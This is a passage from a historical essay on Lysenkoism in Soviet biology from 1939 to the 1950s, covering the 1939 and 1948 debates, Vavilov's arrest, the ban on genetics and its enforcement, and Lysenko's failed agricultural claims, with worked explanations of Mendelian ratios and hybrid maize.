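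Somssich writes that the committee denied Chailakhyan his doctorate, but according to a biography from Yerevan State University, where he had studied, he defended a first thesis in 1934 and a higher doctoral thesis in 1939, and became a professor in 1940. If those dates are correct, Lysenko delayed the degree by about a year. The harassment lasted longer. Chailakhyan's supervisor lost his post, and Chailakhyan lost several, but supporters including Vavilov rehired him each time, for low pay. He could continue working because more than one person had the power to hire him.

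### The debate of October 1939

The second large debate took place in Moscow from 7 to 14 October 1939. The philosophical journal *Under the Banner of Marxism* organised it, and 53 people spoke. The American journal *Science and Society* translated three of the speeches in *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov, 1940).

Vavilov defended genetics mainly by citing its results. American breeders had used it to produce hybrid maize, and farmers sowed more than 15 million acres of the hybrids in 1938. The US Department of Agriculture estimated the gain at two and a half million tons. That is roughly 400 kg per hectare, about five times the gain Lysenko had claimed for vernalized wheat and a hundred times the gain Konstantinov had found. Canadian breeders had crossed wheat species to obtain a wheat that resisted stem rust, and had used it to stop an epidemic.

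Vavilov then turned to the Soviet breeding stations. Breeders elsewhere distinguished a plant's genotype, its hereditary make-up, from its phenotype, the plant as it actually grows, and selected for the genotype. Lysenko denied the distinction, and the agriculture commissariat was making every station adopt his methods, although no experiment had shown a need for the change. At the institute's Polar Station, the staff had stopped crossing wheat and barley and were grafting instead. Lysenko interrupted to ask who had proposed this. When Vavilov blamed Lysenko's influence, Lysenko answered, "My influence has lasted only a year; yours has lasted more than twenty."

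Lysenko began with the deadlines the government had set in January 1939, which gave the academy and the commissariat two to three years to produce a cold-resistant rye and three to five years to produce a high-yielding winter wheat for Siberia. He would bear the responsibility if the varieties did not appear. He said he would gladly adopt the geneticists' theory if they could give even a hint of how to meet the deadlines. They could not, and he took this as evidence against the theory. But a true theory of heredity may well imply that breeding a new wheat takes longer than a government wants to wait.

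Some of Lysenko's criticisms were reasonable. He objected that stations issued specially selected seed to farms without comparing its yield with that of ordinary seed of the same variety, though his own vernalization campaign had lacked the same kind of test. He also quoted Vavilov's statements from a few years earlier that practical breeders at home and abroad made little use of genetics, which were hard to reconcile with Vavilov's claim that they now relied on it everywhere.

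Lysenko was mistaken about Mendel's 3:1 ratio, such as three tall peas to one short. He accepted that it appears as an average over many plants but called it a statistical regularity with no biological meaning. He thought a real law would have to hold in each family separately. He said that he had first declared it impossible for the ratio to do so without doing any experiment, and that his colleagues' experiments had later confirmed this, because families differed and some hybrids had offspring that were all alike.

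Mendel's theory predicts exactly such differences. Each offspring has a one-in-four chance of being short, independently of its siblings, so the chance that a family of eight contains no short plant is

(3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.10.

Of a hundred families of eight plants each, about ten would be entirely tall. Among all 800 plants, the number of short ones would usually be within about 25 of the expected 200. To test the theory, Lysenko's colleagues had to check whether the plant families varied more than expected by chance, which required the statistics he rejected.

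Lysenko's main evidence was a display of grafted tomatoes. A colleague had grafted shoots of the long-fruited variety Humbert onto the round, ribbed Ficarazzi, then sown seed from the grafts. Some of the new plants had round fruit, and some had both shapes on one cluster. Lysenko remarked that the plants varied just as the offspring of an ordinary cross do. They would have looked the same if the seed had been impure or if an insect had carried pollen between the two varieties. Speaking before Lysenko showed the tomatoes, Vavilov had said that botanists had studied such "graft hybrids" closely and found that the cells of each partner kept their own heredity, even where the tissues intertwined. He thought it well worth studying how one partner affects the growth of the other. Chailakhyan's experiments had shown one such effect, a change in flowering that required no change in heredity.

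At least a dozen members of the academy Lysenko headed were dead by the time he told the meeting that the geneticists "cannot adduce one confirmed instance of suppression of their work".

Vavilov had ended his speech by asking for a second journal alongside Lysenko's *Vernalization*, translations of current foreign textbooks, more conferences, and experiments by people on both sides. He also proposed that farms adopt only measures that had passed exact tests. The biologist I. M. Polyakov, who took a middle position, valued some of the genetic work but told Vavilov that he should not "bow slavishly before foreign science".

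The nearest thing to a verdict on the dispute appeared in *Pravda* on 7 December. In *Towards the Advancement of Soviet Genetics*, Mitin (1939), head of the Academy of Sciences' institute of philosophy, praised Lysenko's results but conceded that many still needed checking. He accepted that Mendel had discovered real laws and called Vavilov's seed collection unique in the world. But he rejected the gene as a "metaphysical" idea that stood in the way of research. He thought it absurd that a butterfly's egg should contain genes for the caterpillar, the chrysalis and the adult. It does contain them, and different genes are active at different times, as they are in wheat before and after winter. By 1939 a philosopher could dismiss the central concept of genetics in the party newspaper, though Mitin also wrote that scientists must be free to disagree and that administrators who prevented it should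 lose their posts.

### Vavilov's arrest and the plant institute

Vavilov knew the danger when he told colleagues at the plant institute in March 1939 that "we shall burn, but we shall not retreat from our convictions". In June, four months before the Moscow debate, Prezent and Lysenko officially complained to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet and that he and other geneticists were trying to give the impression that the country persecuted science. In August, the international congress that Moscow had cancelled met in Edinburgh. According to Indiana University Libraries, the Soviet government forbade its delegation to attend, and the organisers left an empty chair on the platform for Vavilov, whom they had elected president.

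The security police arrested Nikolai Vavilov in 1940 while he was on a plant-collecting expedition. They charged him with belonging to a right-wing conspiracy and spying for Britain, and a court sentenced him to death. His son, the physicist Yurii Vavilov, writes in *V dolgom poiske* (2008) that Stalin consented to the sentence. The authorities later commuted it to twenty years in prison, where Vavilov died of starvation and illness on 26 January 1943.

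Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. The plant institute went to Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov's who had sided with Lysenko. Borinskaya and colleagues list the plant institute's losses but call their list far from complete. At least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison after their arrest, including the geneticist Georgii Karpechenko. Another 12 survived long terms of prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs after Vavilov's arrest.

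### Lysenko's part in the arrests

Lysenko did not command the police, who could arrest scientists without his help. The Great Purge began after the murder of the party leader Sergei Kirov in 1934, and it also reached fields that did not interest Lysenko, including astrophysics, as *Anti-science kills* notes. Levit's fall had more to do with eugenics than with agriculture. Vavilov was charged with espionage and conspiracy, and his foreign contacts made him an obvious target in those years.

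The evidence against Lysenko is still strong. At the height of the purge he publicly accused geneticists of obstructing his methods, naming Vavilov and Karpechenko. Borinskaya and colleagues hold that the complaint he and Prezent sent to Molotov in 1939 prompted Vavilov's arrest. More than a year may have passed between the complaint and the arrest, so the police might have arrested Vavilov anyway. But the state had already shot a dozen academicians when Lysenko and Prezent wrote, and they must have known what an accusation of anti-Soviet activity might lead to. Lysenko's responsibility for the deaths at VASKhNIL is harder to establish. His complaint of April 1937 came shortly before the academy's leaders were shot, which is suspicious, but this was also the worst period of a terror that killed officials throughout the country.

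It is much clearer that Lysenko gained from the arrests. They removed the heads of the institutions that had resisted him, and he or his allies took the vacant posts. Whether or not he planned the terror, it settled a dispute that he had been losing on the evidence.

Even so, the terror did not end genetics. Schools and universities went on teaching genetics and evolutionary biology, researchers continued their experiments, and biologists criticised Lysenko openly until 1948. Lysenko complained in 1939 that the universities still taught Mendel and Morgan. After Vavilov's arrest, he and Prezent called for a ban on genetics but did not get one. The removals at the institutes stopped in 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Harper describes the field as almost non-existent for 25 years after the late 1930s, but this fits human genetics better than other branches of genetics.

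## 1945–1948: how genetics was banned

The geneticists who survived the war had lost Vavilov and his institute, but the wartime alliance with the United States and Britain gave them a new argument against Lysenko, because geneticists in those countries regarded his work as pseudoscience. Anton Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist, worked in 1945–46 for Agitprop, the Central Committee's propaganda department. He wrote to the Central Committee that Lysenko's monopoly was damaging the reputation of Soviet science among the Allies. *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (Kojevnikov, 1998) reports that Zhebrak also lobbied for a second genetics institute in the Academy of Sciences, with himself as director.

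Many biologists also had complaints about Lysenko. Borinskaya and colleagues describe many letters to the Central Committee, some from plant breeders, about his intolerance of criticism and his habit of seeking administrative measures against opponents. In December 1945, leaders of the Academy of Sciences protested against his election to its governing Presidium, citing his poor scientific reputation. A year later, despite Lysenko's opposition, the academy elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin a corresponding member, the rank below academician, and began planning an institute for him. In the United States, Dobzhansky translated Lysenko's book *Heredity and Its Variability* in 1946 so that colleagues could judge it. One reviewer called it "a mixture of logical and illogical methods and procedures".

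Foreign support soon became dangerous. As the Cold War began, Andrei Zhdanov, the Politburo member in charge of ideology, led a campaign against servility to the West. Scientists lost access to most Western journals, and new "courts of honour" tried some of them for unpatriotic conduct. One of these courts tried Zhebrak in the autumn of 1947, and the trial ended his political career.

By then Lysenko had given his critics an easier target than his views on genes. Darwin had argued that members of a species compete for food, light and space, and that the better adapted leave more offspring. In a magazine article of 4 November 1947 Lysenko denied this competition. Since he also claimed to be Darwin's true follower, biologists could now attack him in Darwin's defence without mentioning Mendel. Four of them replied in the same magazine on 29 November: the evolutionary biologist Ivan Schmalhausen,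 the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, the biogeographer Aleksandr Formozov, and the dean of biology at Moscow State University. Speakers from several branches of biology criticised Lysenko at conferences at the university that month and in February 1948, and the biology division of the Academy of Sciences held a critical discussion in December. Agitprop quietly allowed all this because it was encouraging scientists to hold "creative discussions".

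### The letters of October 1947

Lysenko had written to Stalin on 27 October, a week before his article appeared. He reported on his branching wheat, which he was growing from seed that Stalin had given him, but he spent most of the letter asking for help against the geneticists. He grouped them with August Weismann, the German zoologist who had argued that heredity passes through the reproductive cells and that changes in the rest of the body cannot alter it. Lysenko wrote that in capitalist countries such theories served eugenics and racism and had no connection with farming. He wanted administrative measures favouring Michurinist biology in research and teaching.

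The claim about farming was false. Lysenko had heard the evidence against it in 1939, when Vavilov described the millions of acres of hybrid maize that American farmers were sowing.

Stalin replied on 31 October that Michurin's concept was the only scientific one and that Weismann's supporters, who denied the inheritance of acquired properties, did not deserve much discussion. "The future belongs to Michurin," he added, and he promised the party's support. The letter was private, so the biologists who answered Lysenko in print a month later could not have known that Stalin had already taken a side.

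### Yuri Zhdanov's lecture

On 1 December 1947 Yuri Zhdanov, a young chemist and the son of Andrei Zhdanov, became head of Agitprop's science section. Several of Lysenko's opponents went to see him. On 10 April 1948 he gave a lecture to party propagandists on disputed questions in Darwinism. He said that Soviet biology had two schools, that both had achievements, and that it was wrong to call genetics a bourgeois science. He also said that Lysenko had no right to present himself as Michurin's only heir, and that his attempts to suppress other approaches had done direct damage. Zhdanov wanted to end monopolies in every field of research. He told the audience that these were his personal views.

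Lysenko had not been invited, but he found out what Zhdanov had said. Kojevnikov writes that Lysenko listened in secret, while the biologist Zhores Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*, writes that he got the text from Mark Mitin, the philosopher who had summed up the 1939 debate in *Pravda*. On 17 April Lysenko complained to Stalin and the elder Zhdanov. He described his school as a persecuted minority and asked, in effect, whether the party had lost confidence in him. After almost a month without a reply, he offered the minister of agriculture his resignation as president of VASKhNIL. The minister could not accept it because the Central Committee controlled the post, so the dispute went to the Politburo.

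Dmitrii Shepilov, who ran Agitprop and had approved the lecture, describes the meeting in memoirs that Medvedev quotes. He recalls that in late May Stalin ignored his defence of the younger Zhdanov, said that the party must support Lysenko and crush "our own Morganists", and blamed Shepilov and Andrei Zhdanov for the affair. Shepilov was one of the accused and wrote long afterwards, but another witness supports the main point. Viacheslav Malyshev, a deputy head of the government, noted in his diary that on 31 May Stalin said there was no room in the party for personal opinions. Stalin also said that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and needed to be kept in check, but that destroying him would only help people like Zhebrak. Stalin therefore knew about Lysenko's scientific mistakes when, two months later, he made it almost impossible for anyone to point them out.

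### Whether the geneticists nearly won

Borinskaya and colleagues write that Lysenko "was guaranteed to win", though many accounts hold that the geneticists came close to defeating him. Solidarity with former allies now looked suspicious. A famine after the war had killed about two million people, and the government needed both someone to blame and someone who promised more grain. Stalin himself believed in the inheritance of acquired characters, a belief that Medvedev traces to an article Stalin wrote in 1906. Stalin's letter of October 1947 is the best evidence for the view that Lysenko was bound to win, since he wrote it before the critical conferences and half a year before Zhdanov's lecture.

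Kojevnikov thinks these disputes could have ended differently and that much depended on how well each side played by the party's rules. Party custom allowed subordinates to criticise their superiors on certain occasions, so Lysenko would have gained little by complaining about criticism from other biologists. He complained instead about an official who had exceeded his authority, which gave Stalin a reason to step in. Two years later, in linguistics, Stalin ruled in favour of conventional scholarship and against a school that called itself Marxist.

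Borinskaya and colleagues argue persuasively that Stalin was very unlikely ever to rule that genetics was correct. But the geneticists were mostly asking only for an institute of their own and a party that tolerated two schools, and for seven months after Stalin's letter they could still hope for both. During that time they published criticism of Lysenko, held conferences and talked to a sympathetic official in the Central Committee's offices. The letter was private and did not by itself close any department, so the geneticists had some chance of surviving alongside Lysenko until late May 1948, when his complaint about Zhdanov reached the Politburo.

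### What Stalin changed in the report

The party leaders first planned to issue a resolution on biology themselves. Andrei Zhdanov edited a draft, and Georgii Malenkov, his rival in the leadership, also signed it. On 15 July the Politburo dropped this plan for one that would make the ruling appear to come from scientists. Its decision, printed in the Russian version of Kojevnikov's article, called Yuri Zhdanov's lecture incorrect and approved a session of VASKhNIL at which Lysenko would report on the state of biology. The Politburo also agreed to appoint new academy members from among the Michurinists.

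Stalin received Lysenko's 49-page draft on about 23 July. Four days later, shortly after ten in the evening, he met Lysenko and Malenkov in his Kremlin office and spent about an hour explaining his corrections. Lysenko kept the marked copy in his office for years to show to visitors, then sent it to the party archive after Stalin's death. The historians Kirill Rossianov and Vladimir Esakov found it there and published their findings in the early 1990s. Medvedev summarises them.

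Stalin removed the word "Soviet" from the title of Lysenko's speech. He cut a section called "The false foundations of bourgeois biology", in which Lysenko argued that all science has a class basis, and wrote beside it, "Ha-ha-ha… and mathematics? and Darwin?" Elsewhere he replaced "bourgeois" with "idealist" or "reactionary". Next to a passage against Morgan and the Danish geneticist Wilhelm Johannsen he wrote, "And Weismann?", and Lysenko and his assistants added twelve paragraphs attacking Weismann. Stalin also wrote a sentence about the quarrel between Weismann's followers and the Lamarckians early in the century. The sentence appears in the English text of the speech, *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko, 1950), which states that "the Lamarckians were closer to the truth" and that Weismann's side was inclined to mysticism.

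The speech Lysenko delivered, after Stalin's edits, still contrasts a "new Soviet biology" with "reactionary biology abroad", and one section has the title "Two Worlds—Two Ideologies in Biology". Medvedev therefore gives Stalin too much credit when he considers him a good editor who softened Lysenko's tone and removed a false opposition between Soviet and Western science.

Cutting the passage on class had a larger effect. If all science depended on class, the party could have rejected genetics for serving the wrong class without deciding whether genes exist. With that argument gone, the report presented Lysenko's doctrine as true in the way that mathematics is true. In the sentence he added, Stalin himself answered a factual question, whether organisms inherit traits their parents acquired. He cited no experiment there, although experiments could settle the question.

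### The August session

About 700 people met at the Ministry of Agriculture in Moscow on 31 July, with a deputy minister presiding. They included researchers, agronomists, livestock specialists, economists and farm-machinery operators. The government had appointed 35 new full members to the academy without the usual election. The official verbatim record counts 47 full members at the session, so if all the new ones came, they made up about three-quarters of them. The organisers prepared in haste, and many of Lysenko's opponents did not know about the meeting. Joseph Rapoport, a geneticist who studied how chemicals cause mutations, heard of it at the last moment and had trouble getting into the building.

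Lysenko's speech filled the first day. On the second, the participants toured his experimental farm. Of the 56 people who then spoke, eight defended genetics. Borinskaya and colleagues report that most biologists disagreed with Lysenko, so this split reflects who was invited far more than what biologists thought. Kojevnikov adds that having a few opponents there suited the organisers, who could present them as a small but militant faction.

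The eight did not ask for a ban on Lysenko's work. Zhebrak and Sos Alikhanian warned that banning genetics would harm agriculture, and Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. Schmalhausen denied opposing Darwin and explained how mutation and selection together produce adaptation. Rapoport said that chemically induced mutations could speed up breeding, and that biologists were close to understanding what genes are made of. Vasilii Nemchinov, head of the Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, defended colleagues whom Lysenko's supporters had attacked.

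Some speakers on Lysenko's side knew that genetics had more merit than they admitted. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, but he told the session that his work rested on Michurinist biology. Iohann Eichfeld, who now ran Vavilov's plant institute, likewise claimed to use Lysenko's methods. Such speeches made it harder to judge Lysenko's doctrine by its results, because listeners would credit it with a wheat bred by genetic methods.

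The botanist Petr Zhukovskii had said he would accept Lysenko's views if Lysenko could show him hybrids produced by grafting. Lysenko brought tomatoes to his closing speech, available in English as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948). He had grafted a variety with deeply cut leaves and yellowish fruit onto one with potato-like leaves and red fruit. Most seed from the lower plant grew into ordinary potato-leaved tomatoes, but six of the new plants had cut leaves, and several of these had yellow fruit.

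Zhukovskii suspected that pollen had passed between the varieties. Lysenko replied that such a cross would produce cut leaves and red fruit in the first generation. This was a fair answer, though it relied on Mendel's finding that one form of a trait can hide the other in a hybrid. But a plant with cut leaves and yellow fruit looks like the variety he had grafted on top, so a few seeds from the upper plant in the wrong packet would have given this result. Lysenko did not say how many plants he had grown in total or describe any precaution against mixing the seed. To rule out a mix-up, someone outside his institute would have had to repeat the graft with pure, carefully labelled seed, and the session ended the same day.

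Lysenko had already told the audience that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it", and everyone stood to applaud. According to Medvedev, Stalin had told him to say this, although the committee had done neither. That morning's *Pravda* carried a letter of repentance from Yuri Zhdanov. Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted on the spot, and all the others except Rapoport did so later. Zhebrak explained in *Pravda* that he had held to his views while the party recognised both schools, but as a party member could not keep them once the Central Committee had called them mistaken. He mentioned no new evidence about heredity. Rapoport refused to admit any mistake, and the party expelled him. He could not return to science for ten years.

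### Why the participants could not know the outcome

Eight people defended genetics at a meeting that Stalin had arranged against it. This was less reckless than it seems, because until *Pravda* printed Lysenko's speech on 4 August, the fifth day, some of those present still believed, with good reason, that the party would not decide a scientific question. In 1939 Mitin had written in *Pravda* that scientists must be free to disagree, and only four months before the session the party's head of science had said that monopolies were harmful.

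The party's customs added to the uncertainty. Kojevnikov explains that members could argue openly about a question until the party ruled on it, and officials even demanded that they do so. After the ruling, the losing side had to "disarm", or publicly renounce its views. To speak safely, a person therefore had to know whether the party had already ruled. Zhukovskii thought it had not, and asked for a free discussion to be held elsewhere. Nikolai Nuzhdin, a supporter of Lysenko, told the session that the discussion had ended in 1939 and that the geneticists had been waging an improper fight ever since.

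Marxist philosophy did not help anyone predict the result, since Prezent had used it to argue first for genes and then against them. Few politicians had their own views about heredity. Scientists on each side tried to win them over by describing a technical dispute in political language, but could not tell which description would appeal to Stalin. Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, counts five scholarly disputes that the party settled between 1947 and 1951, and writes that the experts "could not know in advance" which side it would support. Two Central Committee officials, Shepilov and Yuri Zhdanov, also misjudged Stalin.

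In biology, the outcome may have been open until late May 1948. By 31 July Stalin had edited the report, and only the public was still uncertain. Keeping the decision secret until the last day led the defenders of genetics to identify themselves, as they had in December 1936, whether or not anyone intended this. This time the dismissals began within days.

### How the ban worked

Scientists ordinarily correct a mistake when another laboratory repeats the experiment, an editor prints a conflicting result, a student learns enough to doubt the professor, or a colleague abroad objects. After the session, the authorities blocked these means of correction one after another.

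On 9 August, two days after the closing speech, the Secretariat of the Central Committee began by changing senior appointments at the main colleges of agriculture and biology. Vsevolod Stoletov, a supporter of Lysenko, replaced Nemchinov at the Timiryazev academy, and Lysenko himself took over its department of genetics and breeding. Prezent became head of the biology faculty at Moscow State University and of the department of Darwinism in Leningrad. Schmalhausen lost his university post and then all his duties at the Academy of Sciences. In the 1930s, Chailakhyan had kept working because whenever he lost a job, some other institute could hire him. Now Lysenko's supporters held so many senior posts that a dismissed geneticist had few places left to apply. The new directors also had no reason to let anyone repeat Lysenko's experiments with proper controls.

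The minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, extended the purge to the whole country on 23 August. He ordered colleges to dismiss staff who had actively fought the Michurinists and had failed to teach students in the Michurinist spirit. Vladimir Strunnikov, who later headed a commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, 66 of them professors. Kojevnikov's figure of more than a hundred professors probably refers to the same dismissals. Strunnikov estimated that several thousand people lost their posts or were demoted over the whole period after the session.

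Kaftanov's order also required colleges to rebuild their courses around Michurinist doctrine and "root out" the rival theory. This affected the next generation of biologists more than the current one. A student who never learned how Mendel's ratios arise could not see why Lysenko had been wrong in 1939 to expect exactly three tall peas to one short in every family. Commissions also reviewed the subjects of postgraduate dissertations. A dissertation is often a young scientist's first chance to test an accepted idea, and candidates now needed approval from people who had sworn loyalty to that idea.

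The authorities withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, including works on Darwinism by Schmalhausen and Aleksandr Paramonov. Kaftanov also proposed removing some biology textbooks from public libraries, and Agitprop agreed, but the Secretariat refused. A determined reader could still find an account of genetics, but no teacher could safely recommend it.

Research institutes and journals came under control through the Academy of Sciences, whose Presidium met from 24 to 26 August. The academy's president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, was Nikolai Vavilov's brother. He declared Lysenko's ideas scientifically correct and promised them full support in institutes, journals and publishing. He wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." The physiologist Leon Orbeli, who headed the biology division, would not repent, and the academy replaced him with Aleksandr Oparin, known for his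 theory of the origin of life. In its resolution, the Presidium admitted to having supported "formal-genetic pseudo-science" and named the offending institutes, including those for cell biology and plant physiology. *Party Control of Science-Genetics*, on the website Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, reprints the resolution in English. The academy then closed genetics laboratories and revised research plans and editorial boards. A scientist with a result like Konstantinov's of 1936 would now have struggled to find a Soviet editor willing to print it, and publishing it abroad was forbidden.

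In return for Sergei Vavilov's declaration, the party let the academy carry out its own purge, and the academy dismissed fewer people than the colleges did. A few biologists who still understood genetics therefore kept research jobs, though they could not openly work on genetics.

Laboratories also destroyed their mutant strains and other genetic materials. Geneticists locate genes by crossing strains with known mutations and counting the offspring. Fruit-fly strains have to be kept alive by continuous breeding because flies, unlike seeds, can't be stored. Without these strains, even a biologist who still had a post, a laboratory and a willing director could not repeat many of the experiments behind the chromosome theory. Even if the party changed its mind and let dismissed professors return, they would have to breed the lost strains again from new mutations or obtain them from abroad.

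## 1948–1964: research and farming under one permitted doctrine

After August 1948 no Soviet biologist could safely write that Lysenko was wrong about heredity. But Lysenko still had to deliver the harvests he had promised, and the ban on genetics did not improve his crop yields.

### Branching wheat

Lysenko's largest promise concerned a wheat whose ear splits into several branches and so holds far more grain than an ordinary ear. According to Medvedev, the ancient Egyptians knew this wheat, and Stalin was impressed by the size of the ears when he received some bundles from Georgia in 1946. But the plant needed rich soil and wide spacing, and it put too much of its growth into leaves. When sown as densely as other wheat, it resisted disease poorly and its grain was low in protein. The flour had too little gluten for bread.

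On 30 December 1946 Stalin called Lysenko to the Kremlin and gave him branching wheat seed to experiment with. Medvedev says he gave him a sack, while Borinskaya and colleagues say it was only 200 grams. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to farm branching wheat had failed, but he said he could solve the problem in two or three years by "retraining" the plant. He promised Stalin 15,000 kg per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700–800 kg, or 2,000 kg in exceptionally good conditions. Medvedev puts the promise at 10,000 kg in 1948, with 100,000 hectares planted by 1951.

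Large ears are a poor guide to yield, because the grain on a square metre of field is

number of ears × kernels per ear × weight of one kernel.

A crop's yield cannot be judged from a single ear, because it also depends on how many ears grow on each square metre. As an invented example, an ordinary field might have 125 ears per square metre, each with 20 kernels of 0.03 grams. That makes 75 grams per square metre, or 750 kg per hectare. If a branching ear holds three times as many kernels but each plant needs three times as much room, the yield is the same. To reach 15,000 kg per hectare, the field would need about 830 branching ears per square metre, more than six times the number of ears in the ordinary field.

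Lysenko obtained more seed from Georgia, sowed it in the spring of 1947, and praised the wheat in newspapers and magazines long before the harvest. He reported the results to Stalin on 27 October, in the letter that also asked for help against the geneticists. The wheat had yielded 500 kg per hectare at Odessa, half the regional average, and frost had destroyed the whole crop near Omsk. Yields at Lysenko's own experimental farm near Moscow ranged from 400 to 3,000 kg per hectare. Such a wide range on one farm suggests that soil, spacing or care made much of the difference. Strips of ordinary wheat planted alongside would have shown how much, but Medvedev mentions none.

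Stalin replied that the trials had failed because this was a southern wheat, and Odessa was too dry for it and Moscow had too little sun. He would have tried it near Kiev or in western Ukraine. Medvedev calls this sensible advice, and it may have been, but Stalin assumed that the wheat was valuable and looked only for a reason the trials had not shown it. Lysenko was unlikely to blame the plant, since Stalin had chosen it.

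During the August session, participants visited Lysenko's farm and saw the branching wheat growing. The larger sowings of 1948 failed too, and this time the newspapers did not mention them. Nevertheless, a sculpture of Stalin and Lysenko, with Stalin holding an ear of branching wheat, went up in Stavropol in 1952 and stood until 1961.

### Turning one species into another

Darwin had argued that new species form gradually, as small inherited differences accumulate. Lysenko, who published a paper on species in 1950, held that changed conditions could make one species produce another directly. Somssich lists the transformation of wheat into rye or barley among Lysenko's claims, and Burda mentions the claim that warblers became cuckoos. Young cuckoos appear in warblers' nests because cuckoos lay their eggs there.

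The evidence that wheat could turn into rye was that rye grew where farmers had sown wheat. But rye is a common weed in wheat fields, and its grains can remain in poorly cleaned seed or in the soil from earlier crops. A fair test would require planting individually checked wheat grains in soil heated to kill any other seed. A century earlier, a New York committee had used a microscope to settle a similar claim about wheat and chess, a weedy grass. A Soviet biologist who proposed such an examination after 1948 would have been questioning official doctrine.

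Failure to find rye did not count against Lysenko either, because his followers could always say that the conditions had not been right. The theory also let careless farms blame nature for weeds they had sown themselves. Critics got into print in 1952, when Stalin allowed *Botanicheskii zhurnal* (Botanical Journal) to publish an article by Nikolai Turbin against Lysenko's view of species. Turbin was an insider who had taken over a dismissed geneticist's department in Leningrad after the August session.

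### Trees in clusters

In October 1948 the government announced the Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature, which included belts of forest to shield the southern farmland from dry winds. The historian Paul Josephson describes the belts as 70,000 km long and 30 to 100 metres wide. The reference publisher EBSCO gives about 15 million acres, or 6 million hectares. Belts of the size Josephson describes would cover at most 700,000 hectares, so EBSCO's figure probably includes smaller plantings on individual farms.

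Much of this land was dry steppe where oaks did not naturally grow. Stalin hoped that forest trees would adapt to it if planters sowed seed instead of planting young trees. Lysenko recommended sowing the seed in tight clusters, which he called nests. In 1947 he had denied that members of a species compete with one another, and he now argued that crowded seedlings would hold off the weeds together. As the cluster grew, the surplus seedlings would die and leave room for the rest. EBSCO also describes a hope that the survivors would be adapted to the steppe and would spread by reproducing there.

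Foresters had reason to expect the opposite, because oak seedlings growing side by side draw on the same water, which is what the steppe lacks most. They could have tested this by planting clusters and spaced rows on the same land and counting the living trees for several years. The government started the plan without waiting for such a test. Lysenko (1949) reported on trial sowings in *Opytnye posevy lesnych polos gnezdovym sposobom* (Experimental Sowings of Forest Belts by the Nest Method), published in the third issue of his academy's journal for that year, some months after the plan had begun. Medvedev notes that nobody could expect results from the forest belts for 25 to 30 years.

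The authorities had largely abandoned the belts by the time Stalin died in 1953. EBSCO cites estimates that only about 10% of the trees survived, and blames poor maintenance as well as the climate. These estimates cover the whole programme, so they cannot show how much harm the clusters did.

Even a separate survival rate for the clusters would be hard to interpret. If planters put 30 acorns in each cluster and one oak grows in each, only 3% of the seedlings survive but the belt has no gaps. A more useful measure would be the share of clusters that still held a living tree after several years, compared with rows on similar ground. Because Lysenko expected most seedlings to die, he could dismiss heavy losses as part of the method. Specialists openly criticised cluster planting while he was at the height of his power, perhaps because they could treat it as a forestry question without discussing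 genetics.

### Hybrid maize

Soviet farms would have done better without branching wheat and cluster planting. Lysenko also kept them from using hybrid maize, which worked.

Wind carries maize pollen from plant to plant, so each plant in an ordinary field has two different versions of many genes. In 1908 George Shull described the effects of making maize plants pollinate themselves for several generations and then crossing two of the resulting inbred lines. The inbred plants are weak, but their hybrids are more uniform than ordinary maize and yield more.

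Mendel's rules explain much of this. Each generation of self-pollination halves the share of genes whose two copies differ. After seven generations the share has fallen to

(1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.8%

of its original value. Most maize plants carry some faulty genes, which do little damage as long as the other copy works. Inbreeding brings the faulty copies together in pairs and weakens the plants, but different lines end up with different faults. Suppose one line has two working copies of gene A and two faulty copies of gene B, while a second line has the reverse. Every hybrid between them receives a working copy of both genes and outgrows its parents. The hybrids are also alike, because each inbred line has only one version of nearly every gene to pass on.

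The advantage fades if a farmer sows seed saved from the hybrids. Each plant of the next generation has a one-in-four chance of two faulty copies of A and, if the genes lie on different chromosomes, a separate one-in-four chance of two faulty copies of B. The chance of escaping both is

(3/4)² = 9/16,

so 7 plants in 16 have at least one of the weaknesses. Farms therefore need new hybrid seed every year, and breeders have to keep the inbred lines going to produce it.

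Somssich writes that Lysenko banned hybrid maize because he considered it part of modern genetics. Hybrid breeding also made little sense under his own theory. If good conditions improve a plant's heredity, a breeder who spends seven years weakening plants by inbreeding is wasting time. Soviet farms went on sowing ordinary varieties, or crosses between varieties, which give a smaller and less even gain than hybrids of inbred lines.

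By the early 1950s almost all American maize was hybrid. Somssich says the news reached Russia in 1956, but Vavilov had told Lysenko about the American results in 1939. The war caused some of the delay after that, and Lysenko caused much of the rest. Khrushchev was enthusiastic about maize but optimistic about where it would grow, and Lysenko's theory encouraged that optimism. Medvedev recalls that Khrushchev believed in growing it near Leningrad and Arkhangelsk and even hoped to "adapt" it to the Urals and Siberia.

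### Rédei's experiment

In 1953 the Hungarian ministry of agriculture assigned a young plant biologist, György Rédei, to confirm that chilling turned winter wheat into spring wheat and that later generations inherited the change. Somssich stresses that the ministry did not ask Rédei to test the claim. Rédei found no inherited effect and published this result in Hungarian. Biologists would now expect this result, because the wheat embryo resets its response to cold.

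The Soviet journal *Izvestiya Akademii Nauk SSSR* then printed the paper in Russian. When Rédei asked for a translation back into Hungarian, he found that the editor, Ivan Glushchenko, had changed the results to confirm Lysenko's.

Farm chairmen in the vernalization campaign had reason not to report bad results. Rédei published his bad result, but the version that reached Soviet readers presented it as a good one. A biologist in Moscow looking for independent evidence would have found what appeared to be confirmation from a foreign laboratory, with nothing in the text to arouse suspicion. Further experiments abroad would not have helped if their results reached Moscow through the same editor. Detecting the change required comparing the Soviet version with the Hungarian original, and few Soviet biologists read Hungarian.

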